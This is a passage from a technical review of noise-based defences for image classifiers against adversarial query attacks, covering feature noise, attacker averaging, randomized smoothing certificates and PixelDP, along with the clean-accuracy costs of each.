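where ∇_z m is the margin's gradient with respect to the features and ∇ₓ m its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker misjudges the step when s and s + e have opposite signs. Divide s and e by their standard deviations and plot them as a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the misjudged steps fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(√r). The probability of a misjudgement is therefore

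arctan(√r) / π.

It never exceeds one half, at which point the attacker is guessing. In the same model, if the attacker keeps every step that appears to lower the margin, these mistakes reduce the average progress per comparison by a factor of √(1 + r).

| r | Steps misjudged | Progress per comparison, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 71% |
| 9 | 40% | 32% |
| 50 | 46% | 14% |

An attacker who misjudges 40% of steps still makes about a third of the usual progress, partly because most of the misjudged steps have little effect.

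The formula also shows why the defence reduces accuracy very little. Suppose a clean image has a margin of 5, a typical step changes the margin by 0.1, and the noise changes it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then r is 50 and the attacker is nearly guessing, but the clean image is ten standard deviations from being misclassified. The noise causes errors only on images already close to the boundary. With a margin of 0.5, a single draw of the noise gives the right label 84% of the time. To reduce a margin of 5 to zero, the attacker needs about 125 comparisons without noise and about 900 with it, which is still well within the limit of 10,000 queries common in these tests.

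### Which layer to choose

On VGG19, Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Square Attack with noise after different blocks of layers:

| Block with noise | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 28.9% | 70.7% | 71.7% | 58.4% | 53.8% |

They write that noise in deeper layers is consistently more effective, but here accuracy under attack peaks in the middle of the network. VGG19 showed the same pattern in a second test, in which noise at each layer lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Its accuracy under attack was 41.0% with noise at layer 1, 68.9% at layer 8 and 55.9% at layer 15. On a vision transformer, accuracy did rise with depth, from 67.5% at layer 1 to 78.0% at layer 11.

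Comparing layers at equal σ can be misleading. With the same σ at every layer, the transformer's accuracy under attack fell from 77.3% at layer 1 to 48.3% at layer 11, the reverse of the previous result. The margin's gradient was about a third as large at layer 11, so the same σ disturbed the margin less there.

The choice of layer matters because the length of the feature gradient varies between images. If it were the same for every image, moving the noise to another layer would have the same effect as changing σ. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a good layer has large gradients on images with large margins, which can tolerate the disturbance, and small gradients on images near the boundary. They also found that at deeper layers of VGG19 the feature gradient grew relative to the pixel gradient as an attack progressed, which raises r. This happened much less in ResNet50 and in DeiT, a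 second transformer, where feature noise also had less advantage over pixel noise.

### Results against ordinary query attacks

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues added noise only near the end of the network. They set σ to give up a chosen amount of clean accuracy, which makes feature noise and pixel noise comparable. These are their ImageNet results after 10,000 queries, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a target loss of about two points of clean accuracy:

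| Network and noise | Clean | Square | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pixels | 78.5% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet50, features | 78.4% | 41.5% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| VGG19, pixels | 71.4% | 17.8% | 11.5% | 27.1% |
| VGG19, features | 71.2% | 22.2% | 28.4% | 32.8% |
| DeiT, pixels | 79.6% | 66.0% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| DeiT, features | 79.8% | 69.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| ViT, pixels | 77.1% | 60.9% | 59.2% | 52.7% |
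| ViT, features | 77.2% | 62.9% | 58.1% | 55.3% |

SignHunter is a score-based attack that flips the signs of parts of the perturbation and keeps the flips that help. Without noise, all four networks fell to 8% accuracy or less under each of the three attacks, so both kinds of noise raised accuracy substantially.

The advantage of feature noise over pixel noise is much smaller. It is clear on VGG19, but on the other networks it is at most three percentage points, and pixel noise did slightly better under NES. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The largest advantage was on CIFAR-10, where VGG19 with 94.9% clean accuracy kept 58.4% accuracy under the Square Attack with feature noise and 27.1% with pixel noise.

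The rule for counting an attack as successful affects measured robustness more than the choice between pixel and feature noise. Nguyen and colleagues ran each candidate image nine times and accepted it only if most runs gave a wrong class, without counting these runs as queries. When they let a single wrong answer end the attack, ViT's ImageNet accuracy under attack fell from 60.2% to 44.8% with feature noise and from 58.1% to 44.0% with pixel noise, at noise levels that lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The majority rule identifies true adversarial perturbations of the noisy model, but the lower figures are more relevant if an attacker needs only one wrong answer.

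### Averaging over queries

An attacker can query each image several times and average the scores. Averaging nine answers per image brings r from 9 back to 1 and reduces the share of misjudged steps from 40% to 25%. In the linear model, however, nine separate noisy steps would achieve more, because averaging takes nine times as many queries and makes each comparison only 2.2 times as productive. Tripling the step size also brings r from 9 back to 1, without extra queries, as long as the margin remains roughly linear over the longer step.

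The measured results fit this calculation for one attack but not for the other two. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with feature noise, Nguyen and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | 1,000 queries, no averaging | 10,000 queries, no averaging | 10,000 queries, ten per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 92.2% | 77.9% | 86.0% |
| Square | 61.0% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 43.2% | 42.4% | 17.0% |

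Giving the NES attack more queries lowered the classifier's accuracy, but using them for averaging weakened the attack, as the linear model predicts. Ten times as many queries barely helped the other two attacks until they used averaging, which cut accuracy by more than half.

A likely reason is that a random search can save queries by storing the lowest margin seen so far instead of querying the current image again. With noise, the stored margin tends to be too low, because the search keeps errors that favour the attacker. If it is 1.0 too low and a typical step changes the margin by 0.1, the attacker will reject nearly every good step that follows, and the search will stall. Averaging makes these errors smaller. Querying the current image again at each step would remove the stored error and only double the number of queries. If this explanation is right, much of the robustness under unaveraged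 Square and SignHunter attacks comes from a flaw in the attacks that an informed attacker could fix.

Feature noise preserved accuracy better than pixel noise when the attacker averaged repeated answers. Under the Square Attack with ten answers per image and 10,000 queries, VGG19's accuracy was 23.1% with feature noise and 3.2% with pixel noise, and ResNet50's was 21.1% and 13.3%. Without averaging, larger square patches lowered VGG19's accuracy with feature noise from 61.0% to 54.9%. Nguyen and colleagues varied the patch size and the averaging separately, so feature noise has not been tested against the jointly tuned attacks that Qin and colleagues used against pixel noise.

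Averaging can also help decision-based attacks, but only with many queries. Byun and colleagues tested HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels, against pixel noise on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 queries, taking the majority of five answers per image lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. They conclude that a limited query budget restricts averaging. With 200,000 queries, taking the majority of 20 answers raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

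### Attackers who use less, or other, information

Noise in the scores doesn't hinder decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, one such attack, RayS, reduced the accuracy of VGG19 with feature noise to 15.4%, compared with 62.8% under Square Attack without averaging at about the same noise strength. SignFlip, another decision-based attack, reduced it to only 76.5%, though this was still worse than the 86.0% with pixel noise. A defender can't choose the attack, so the 15.4% under RayS is more informative than the higher accuracies under the other two.

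Perturbations often transfer between networks, so an attacker can also train a substitute model and use its gradients to guide the queries. Byun and colleagues found that pixel noise alone could not effectively stop such an attack. Combined with adversarial training, the noise reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%. Nguyen and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their threat model, but feature noise should have the same weakness.

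Recent work has tested feature noise again and proposed alternatives that alter only the returned scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, succeeded 77.5% of the time against feature noise on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers per image instead of using one raised the attack's success rate from 58.9% to 71.6% over the same number of steps.

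Their own defence multiplies all the scores by one random positive number before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and attacks that averaged ten answers per image succeeded less often against it, 42.5% to 55.5% of the time. But the multiplier is the same for every class, so the ratio between two score gaps doesn't change. The averaging attack didn't use this, but an attacker could remove most of the randomness from a single query by rescaling each answer to a fixed length, except where rounding has pushed the probabilities to 0 or 1.

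In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that a determined attacker can average out random noise, so they use a fixed distortion instead. Their method adjusts the probabilities the model returns, without changing the predicted class, so that the gradient an attacker would infer points away from the true one. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this method, compared with 80.5% against pixel noise. The main comparison doesn't include feature noise.

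An attacker can't remove a fixed distortion by averaging repeated queries, but can learn its pattern. Dashtbani and colleagues showed this with an earlier defence, AAA, which also distorts the scores deterministically. They raised the Square Attack's success rate against it from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing direction whenever the search got stuck. A defence that preserves every label also can't hinder a decision-based attack, which uses only the labels. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, RayS reduced the accuracy of networks with AAA to 0.1%, about the same as with no defence.

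### Is the accuracy cost minimal?

Nguyen and colleagues describe the defence's effect on accuracy as minimal. They chose the noise strength to meet a target loss of about one or two percentage points on ImageNet and two or four on CIFAR-10, so the small loss is partly a design choice. VGG19 on ImageNet exceeded the target, losing three points, from 74.2% to 71.2%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.0% at the milder setting, nearly doubling its error rate, and to 93.5% at the stronger one, nearly tripling it.

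Feature noise still reduces clean accuracy much less than adversarial training, which had 61.6% clean accuracy in Qin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, against 74.9% for an ordinary network. But adversarial training removes some of the misleading inputs, whereas feature noise mainly makes them harder to find. Many remained in Nguyen and colleagues' own white-box test, which used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Feature noise raised VGG19's accuracy only from 3.7% to 6.1%. It raised ViT's from 1.7% to 26.0%, though noisy gradients may account for part of that gain.

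Adversarial training and feature noise work well together. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with feature noise and 77.8% with both. Adversarial training makes the gradients smaller, which may explain this result, because the attacker then learns less from each step and the defender can use stronger noise for the same clean accuracy.

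A defender could try to recover the lost accuracy by running each input many times and returning the averaged scores. Qin and colleagues note that this would defeat the purpose of the noise against a query attack, because each query would give the attacker a more accurate estimate.

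## Voting over noisy features and the guarantees it gives

Running each input many times helps a query attacker, but it also lets the defender guarantee some predictions. If enough noisy copies get the same class, no perturbation below a certain size can change the majority vote, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof is simplest for noise on the pixels. It extends to noise on hidden features if the defender can bound how much the earlier layers magnify a change.

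### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and add independent Gaussian noise of strength σ to its input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. If that class has a vote share of at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

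R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. At σ = 0.5, vote shares of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 give certified radii of 0.13, 0.64 and 1.16.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on the input x and the other on x + δ. The clouds overlap, so a base classifier that usually answers "cat" on the first must also answer "cat" on part of the second. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier with a vote share of p on the first cloud does worst on the second. An argument from hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote share on the second cloud is

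Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share to 61% at worst.

This radius allows for the possibility that all the other votes go to a single class. If the runner-up's share is at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be positive even when p is below one half. In the earlier example, "cat" had 48% of the votes and each dog breed had 26%, which gives a radius of 0.15 at σ = 0.5.

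Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary at every σ. Smoothing doesn't change that classifier's answers, so it proves the existing robustness without adding to it. As with the other defences, any increase in robustness has to come from training or from a nonlinear margin.

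### Why the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses δ. Even an attacker who knows the weights and σ, and averages gradients over any number of draws, can't find a perturbation within the radius that changes the ideal vote, because none exists. Gradient obfuscation can't inflate the radius, because the defender computes it from vote counts on the unperturbed image, without running an attack.

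The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single noisy run. Just inside the radius, the correct class may have barely more than half the votes, so a defender who answers from one draw could be wrong almost half the time. The defender must also keep the draws secret until the attacker has committed to an input, because a perturbation fitted to known draws could mislead a vote over them. The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be incorrect.

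### Estimating the vote share

For a neural network, the defender has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new copies to count its votes. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

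Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point where the two leading classes almost tie. The ideal vote there is still correct, but the defender rarely has enough copies to be sure of it.

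Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Cohen and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on noisy ImageNet images and certified 500 test images:

| σ (pixels from 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
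|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

They also list 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5. That can't be right, because 100,000 copies limit the radius to about 1.9 at this noise strength. The figure probably belongs to σ = 1.0.

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but lowers both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii. The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 388ε. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about two thirds of one pixel step (1/255), whereas RobustBench's ImageNet budget is four steps.

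### Moving the noise behind the first layers

The same theorem applies to a vote over g(h(x) + n), with the features h(x) as the input to g. If the winning class has a vote share of at least p, adding a perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) to the features cannot change the vote. But the attacker perturbs pixels, and the layers in h may magnify the perturbation.

The defender therefore needs a Lipschitz constant L for h, a number such that

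‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every x and δ. A perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p)/L then can't move the features far enough to change the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 in feature space. If L = 2, it is 0.32 at the input.

Only the ratio σ/L matters, so σ again has to be judged relative to the scale of the features.

Multiplying the constants of stacked layers gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. Ten layers that each at most double a change give L = 1,024, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.0006. The real magnification may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. But measuring how far known attacks move the features doesn't give the upper bound that a proof requires.

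A network with noise on both its pixels and its features can avoid this problem. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so the defender can treat the feature noise as part of the base classifier and certify with the pixel noise alone. Random Self-Ensemble, with σ = 0.2 on its pixels, could certify a radius of 0.26 on an image with a 90% vote share, provided it counted votes instead of averaging probabilities. The feature noise would increase this radius only by raising the vote share.

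Shaped noise gives a radius that depends on direction. For noise with an invertible covariance matrix C, a feature change d can't alter the vote if √(dᵀC⁻¹d) is below Φ⁻¹(p). For the earlier ellipse, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the guarantee at a vote share of 0.9 covers changes of up to 1.72 along the long axis and 0.57 along the short one. Without knowing more about h, the defender can rely only on the smaller figure. Shaping the noise therefore improves the certificate at a given vote share only if pixel changes move the features mostly along the long axis.

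### PixelDP

The first certified defence of this kind, PixelDP, already allowed noise inside the network. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, adapting a method for protecting the records in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its outputs. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

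Let A(x) be the network's random output, and let γ and β be two small privacy parameters. The noise must ensure that

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^γ P(A(x + δ) ∈ S) + β

for every set of outputs S and every δ up to a chosen size. The same inequality then holds for the average score of each class, if scores lie between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the highest average score and s₂ the second highest. The perturbation can lower s₁ and raise s₂ only so far, and the prediction can't change if

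s₁ > e^(2γ) s₂ + (1 + e^γ)β.

The required noise strength is proportional to the size of the perturbation and to the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. For ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant L. Computation after the noise can't weaken the guarantee, so the rest of the network can have any form, as long as no connection bypasses the noise.

Lecuyer and colleagues consider four positions for the noise layer:

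| Position | Bounding the sensitivity to ℓ2 changes |
|---|---|
| On the image | It is exactly 1 |
| After the first layer | It is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix |
| Deeper in the network | The product of the layers' bounds is valid but increasingly loose |
| In an autoencoder before the classifier | The same rules apply inside the autoencoder |

They recommend placing the noise early. Common components such as batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the data, don't seem to have usable bounds. Even the bound for a single layer was loose for ℓ∞ attacks, and they concluded that a practical defence would need tighter bounds.

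Training can again weaken the effect of the noise by enlarging the features. Here, this raises the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, which undermines the guarantee. For ℓ2 attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues adjust the weights of these layers after every training step to keep the sensitivity at 1. The proof would also hold for a network trained without noise, but such a network had a certified accuracy close to zero.

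The autoencoder let them defend a large pretrained ImageNet network without retraining it from scratch. They added the noise after the autoencoder's first convolutional layer and then fine-tuned the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Certified accuracy was 60% for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.1, and clean accuracy fell by 9.2 points from 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at that radius was also 60%, and clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points from 95.5%.

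These radii are small partly because the privacy argument is loose. Suppose each run casts one vote, the two classes have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, σ = 0.5 and the sensitivity is 1. With the best γ and β, the privacy argument gives a radius of about 0.20, whereas Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 for the same votes. A defender can use Cohen and colleagues' formula with PixelDP's noise layers and divide the radius by the same sensitivity.

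### What happens in high dimensions

The formula for the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), doesn't contain the number of input values, d. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can have larger radii because they tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224×224 image to 56×56 averages blocks of 16 pixels and divides the noise strength by four. A classifier for the larger image could therefore tolerate four times the σ, which would quadruple the radius.

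But the same visible change also has four times the ℓ2 length when it covers 16 times as many pixels, so the larger radius protects against the same visible changes as before. The corresponding ℓ∞ guarantee also stays the same.

High dimension limits the radius that smoothing can certify for ℓp norms with p above 2, which limit individual values more strictly than ℓ2 does (here p is the norm's index, not the vote share). *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a large class of noise distributions that are independent across values. It proves that the largest certifiable radius for these norms falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves the best rate, so another distribution from this class can improve the radius by a constant factor at most. The review *Rethinking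 Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites such results as a limit on the claim that smoothing scales easily to larger images.

Dual randomized smoothing addresses ℓ2 attacks. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state that the upper bound on the ℓ2 radius also falls as 1/√d. Since the formula has no d, any such decline must come from σ or the vote shares. For example, the noise has a length of about σ√d, so if a classifier could tolerate only a fixed length, σ would have to fall as 1/√d.

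Their method down-samples the image into two smaller images with m and n values, where m + n = d. It smooths each one separately and derives a guarantee for the original image. The upper bound on the radius it can certify then falls as 1/√m + 1/√n. With two equal halves, this is about 2.8/√d, nearly three times the rate for the whole image. The radius certified for a particular image can be smaller, depending on how the classifier votes.

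Another approach adds noise only in the directions where images vary. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) puts a linear projection before the network and confines the noise to the projection's subspace. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, work out the guarantee such a method gives at the input. They project the pixels onto k principal components, add noise to the k coordinates, restore the image to its original size and classify it.

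The projection multiplies the image by Uᵀ, as in the linear reduction described earlier. This never lengthens a vector, so L = 1 and the radius R carries back to the input unchanged. A 2021 method that Pfrommer and colleagues describe uses an orthogonal encoder for the same reason, mainly to make smoothing faster. They go further by certifying every perturbation that satisfies

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder with radius R within the subspace and unlimited extent in the discarded directions, though pixels have a fixed range. Unlike the uncertified projection defences, the method therefore proves that perturbations in the discarded directions have no effect.

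Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods by the volume of the certified region inside the cube of possible images:

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, 450 components | 85.8% | at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN, 150 components | 91.4% | at least 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

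The differences in volume look huge because volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius. On CIFAR-10, making an ordinary ball's radius about 2.5 times as large would also increase its volume by 1,202 orders of magnitude. Attackers look for the weakest direction, and volume is a poor measure of robustness there. Within the subspace, the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the method hardly changes the guarantee against perturbations in that subspace.

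An attacker can exploit the discarded directions in an undefended network. Pfrommer and colleagues ran PGD with perturbations confined to these low-variance components. With roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget, this restricted attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD. Projection removes this weaker attack but lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points.

### A certificate without noise

A defender can also certify a prediction from the geometry of the feature space, without adding noise during training or testing and without voting. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) start with a pretrained image encoder that adversarial fine-tuning has already made more robust. They freeze it and train a few added layers so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud, then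 fit a mean and covariance matrix to each class.

The classifier gives each class a score based on the distance to its mean, measured relative to the spread of the cloud, with corrections for the cloud's size and the class's frequency. The margin m between the two highest scores is positive, and the scores are quadratic functions of the features. A feature change of length r can therefore lower the margin over any other class by at most 2cr + ar². Here c is computed from the means and covariances at the current point, and a is zero or positive and depends on how the covariances differ. Solving for r gives the certified radius in feature space:

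R = m / ( c + √(c² + am) ).

If a = 0, this is m/(2c). Computing the radius requires no sampling, and the defender again divides it by a Lipschitz constant to obtain the radius at the input. (The printed theorem multiplies only part of the denominator by this constant, but the derivation requires all of it.)

The feature-space radius is valid whether or not the features are Gaussian, because it follows from the score functions alone. The Gaussian assumption matters when predicting how many images the method will certify. If the true feature distribution has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ from the fitted mixture, certified accuracy is lower than under the mixture by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed a test of normality, but that test doesn't measure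 κ.

These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, beside two methods that use smoothing:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of smoothed networks | 72.6% | 67.2% | 60.2% | 39.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

The comparison has a serious weakness because the reported radii depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant, which can be too low. Emmanouilidis and colleagues need this constant for a large encoder near each image, and they estimate it with CLEVER, using gradients at sampled points. If the estimate is 1 and the true constant is 2, the reported radius is twice as large as the proof allows. Smoothing also relies on sampling, but its error probability has a known limit, while the error in the CLEVER estimate has none. The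 reported accuracies are therefore estimates of certified accuracy, not proven lower bounds.

On ImageNet, the method's reported accuracy is 45.7% at radius 1.0 and 31.1% at radius 2.0, with no clean accuracy given. Smoothing combined with a diffusion model that removes the noise reached 54.3% and 29.5% at the same radii. The method took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 3.0 for ordinary smoothing, so the closed-form radius saved little time. Estimating the Lipschitz constant probably takes most of the 2.7 minutes.

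### Averaging shifted features without a certificate

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* also combines many versions of an image's features, but it gives no guarantee. Stochastic resonance is a signal-processing technique that recovers fine detail by adding small disturbances to a signal before each coarse measurement and combining the results. In this method, the disturbances are shifts of the image by a few whole pixels, not Gaussian noise added to the features.

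The network computes a feature map for each shifted copy. The method then realigns each map with the original image and averages the maps before the remaining layers classify the result. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies. The method needs no retraining.

To first order, a perturbation changes the realigned features of copy i by some vector vᵢ. If these vectors are nearly uncorrelated across N copies, their average is typically 1/√N as long as a single vector, or a seventh as long for 49 copies. The content of the image stays roughly aligned across the copies, so it survives the averaging. But an attacker who knows the shifts can look for a perturbation whose effects on the copies add up.

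The proof used for smoothing also doesn't apply to averaging over a fixed set of shifts. That proof relies on Gaussian noise giving an image and its perturbed version overlapping distributions, so that the votes on one restrict the votes on the other. Applying a fixed set of shifts to both images generally produces two sets with no image in common.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved an adversarially trained 18-layer network with almost no loss of clean accuracy:

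| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 46.4% | 44.1% |
| With averaging, attacker unaware of it | 84.9% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| With averaging, attacker uses every shifted copy | 84.9% | 52.4% | – |

The PGD attack that fully accounted for the averaging took eight times as long as usual but still left accuracy six points above that of adversarial training alone. AutoAttack lowered accuracy more, even though it did not account for the averaging. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.8%, and a version of AutoAttack that accounted for the averaging would probably lower that bound further. The shifts are fixed, so the combined classifier is deterministic and an evaluator could run that version without averaging over random draws.

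The gains were larger on a small ImageNet vision transformer with 72.9% clean accuracy. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 27.9% with shifts of up to one pixel, 36.4% with two and 42.5% with three, compared with about 4% for the network alone. The attacks were apparently computed without the averaging, so these figures measure how well averaging corrects perturbations made for the original network.

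## How much clean accuracy the measured robustness costs

The defences described so far reduce clean accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points, but they were tested on different networks and against different attacks. Experiments that change only the noise strength show the loss in accuracy more clearly.

### Changing only the noise strength

Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images at test time, using an 18-layer network that had never trained with noise. They drew each noise value uniformly between −B and B, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

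| Largest noise value (B) | Clean accuracy | Points lost per extra 0.01 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.56% | – |
| 0.009 | 93.52% | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 92.59% | 0.4 |
| 0.07 | 85.20% | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 70.67% | 4.8 |

The standard deviation of this noise is B/√3, so σ is only about 0.06 in the last row. Accuracy falls faster as the noise grows because weak noise affects only the few images near a decision boundary, while noise that shifts the margin by as much as its typical size makes the classifier get many images wrong.

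ParamNet, a VGG16 network with noise added to its weights, lost almost no clean accuracy at a noise strength of σ = 0.01 but gained no robustness to the C&W attack. At σ = 0.02, with the noise added only at test time, its predictions were no better than chance. Adding the noise during training as well restored clean accuracy. It also allowed σ to be raised to 0.07, which made the network more robust but lowered clean accuracy again.

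According to Dziedzic and Krishnan, training with the noise becomes essential when σ approaches the standard deviation of the values it disturbs. In their networks, that standard deviation was about ten times larger for features than for weights. They give this as one reason RobustNet, with noise on the image and the features, was much more robust than ParamNet. RobustNet was less robust when the noise was only on the image or only at the inner layers.

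Strong noise lowers clean accuracy even when the network is trained with it. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy images, and clean accuracy still fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0.

### Two kinds of overlap

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measures how noise both increases robustness and reduces clean accuracy. Its image networks begin with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and add Gaussian noise to the filters' output. Training can't change the filters, so it can't reduce the noise's relative size by enlarging their output.

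For each image, they collected noisy features from the clean version and from adversarially perturbed versions, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They divided its error on new examples by the error of random guessing, which gives a score of 0 when the groups are fully separable and 1 when they overlap completely. They also measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the features of different classes.

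On CIFAR-10, stronger noise increased the overlap between clean and attacked features of the same image, which helps robustness, but it also made the classes harder to separate. Clean accuracy fell as the noise level σ increased, while robust accuracy was highest at an intermediate σ.

Two Gaussian clouds reproduce this pattern. If their centres are a distance d apart and both have noise strength σ, their overlap on the same scale is 2Φ(−d/(2σ)). Suppose an attack moves the features by 1 and the centres of two classes are 4 apart:

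| σ | Overlap of clean and attacked features | Overlap of the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the useful overlap and barely increases the harmful overlap between classes. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds 0.10 to the useful overlap and 0.30 to the harmful overlap.

Overlap limits the damage an attack can do, because a classifier must treat identical features identically. With an overlap of 0.62, the attack can lower the probability of a correct answer by at most 38 percentage points, whatever the classifier. Randomized smoothing's guarantee is based on the same fact. But if the attack moves the features by 3 instead of 1, the overlap at σ = 1 falls to 0.13. Dapello and colleagues also found less overlap under stronger attacks.

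They repeated the experiment with a network that recognises spoken words. The network first computes a cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear, and they added Gaussian noise to it. Each step of their attack used the average of eight gradients. Robustness again peaked at an intermediate σ, where the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one.

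Dapello and colleagues also tested networks that were trained with noise but run without it. These were still considerably more robust than networks trained without noise, and adding noise at test time increased robustness further. The gain from training with noise can't come from random gradients, because the network is deterministic when attacked. This is consistent with the earlier results for PNI, whose weights were less robust than those from plain adversarial training when the noise was off, because adversarial training is a much harder baseline to beat than the undefended network Dapello and colleagues used.

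### Why robustness and accuracy can conflict without noise

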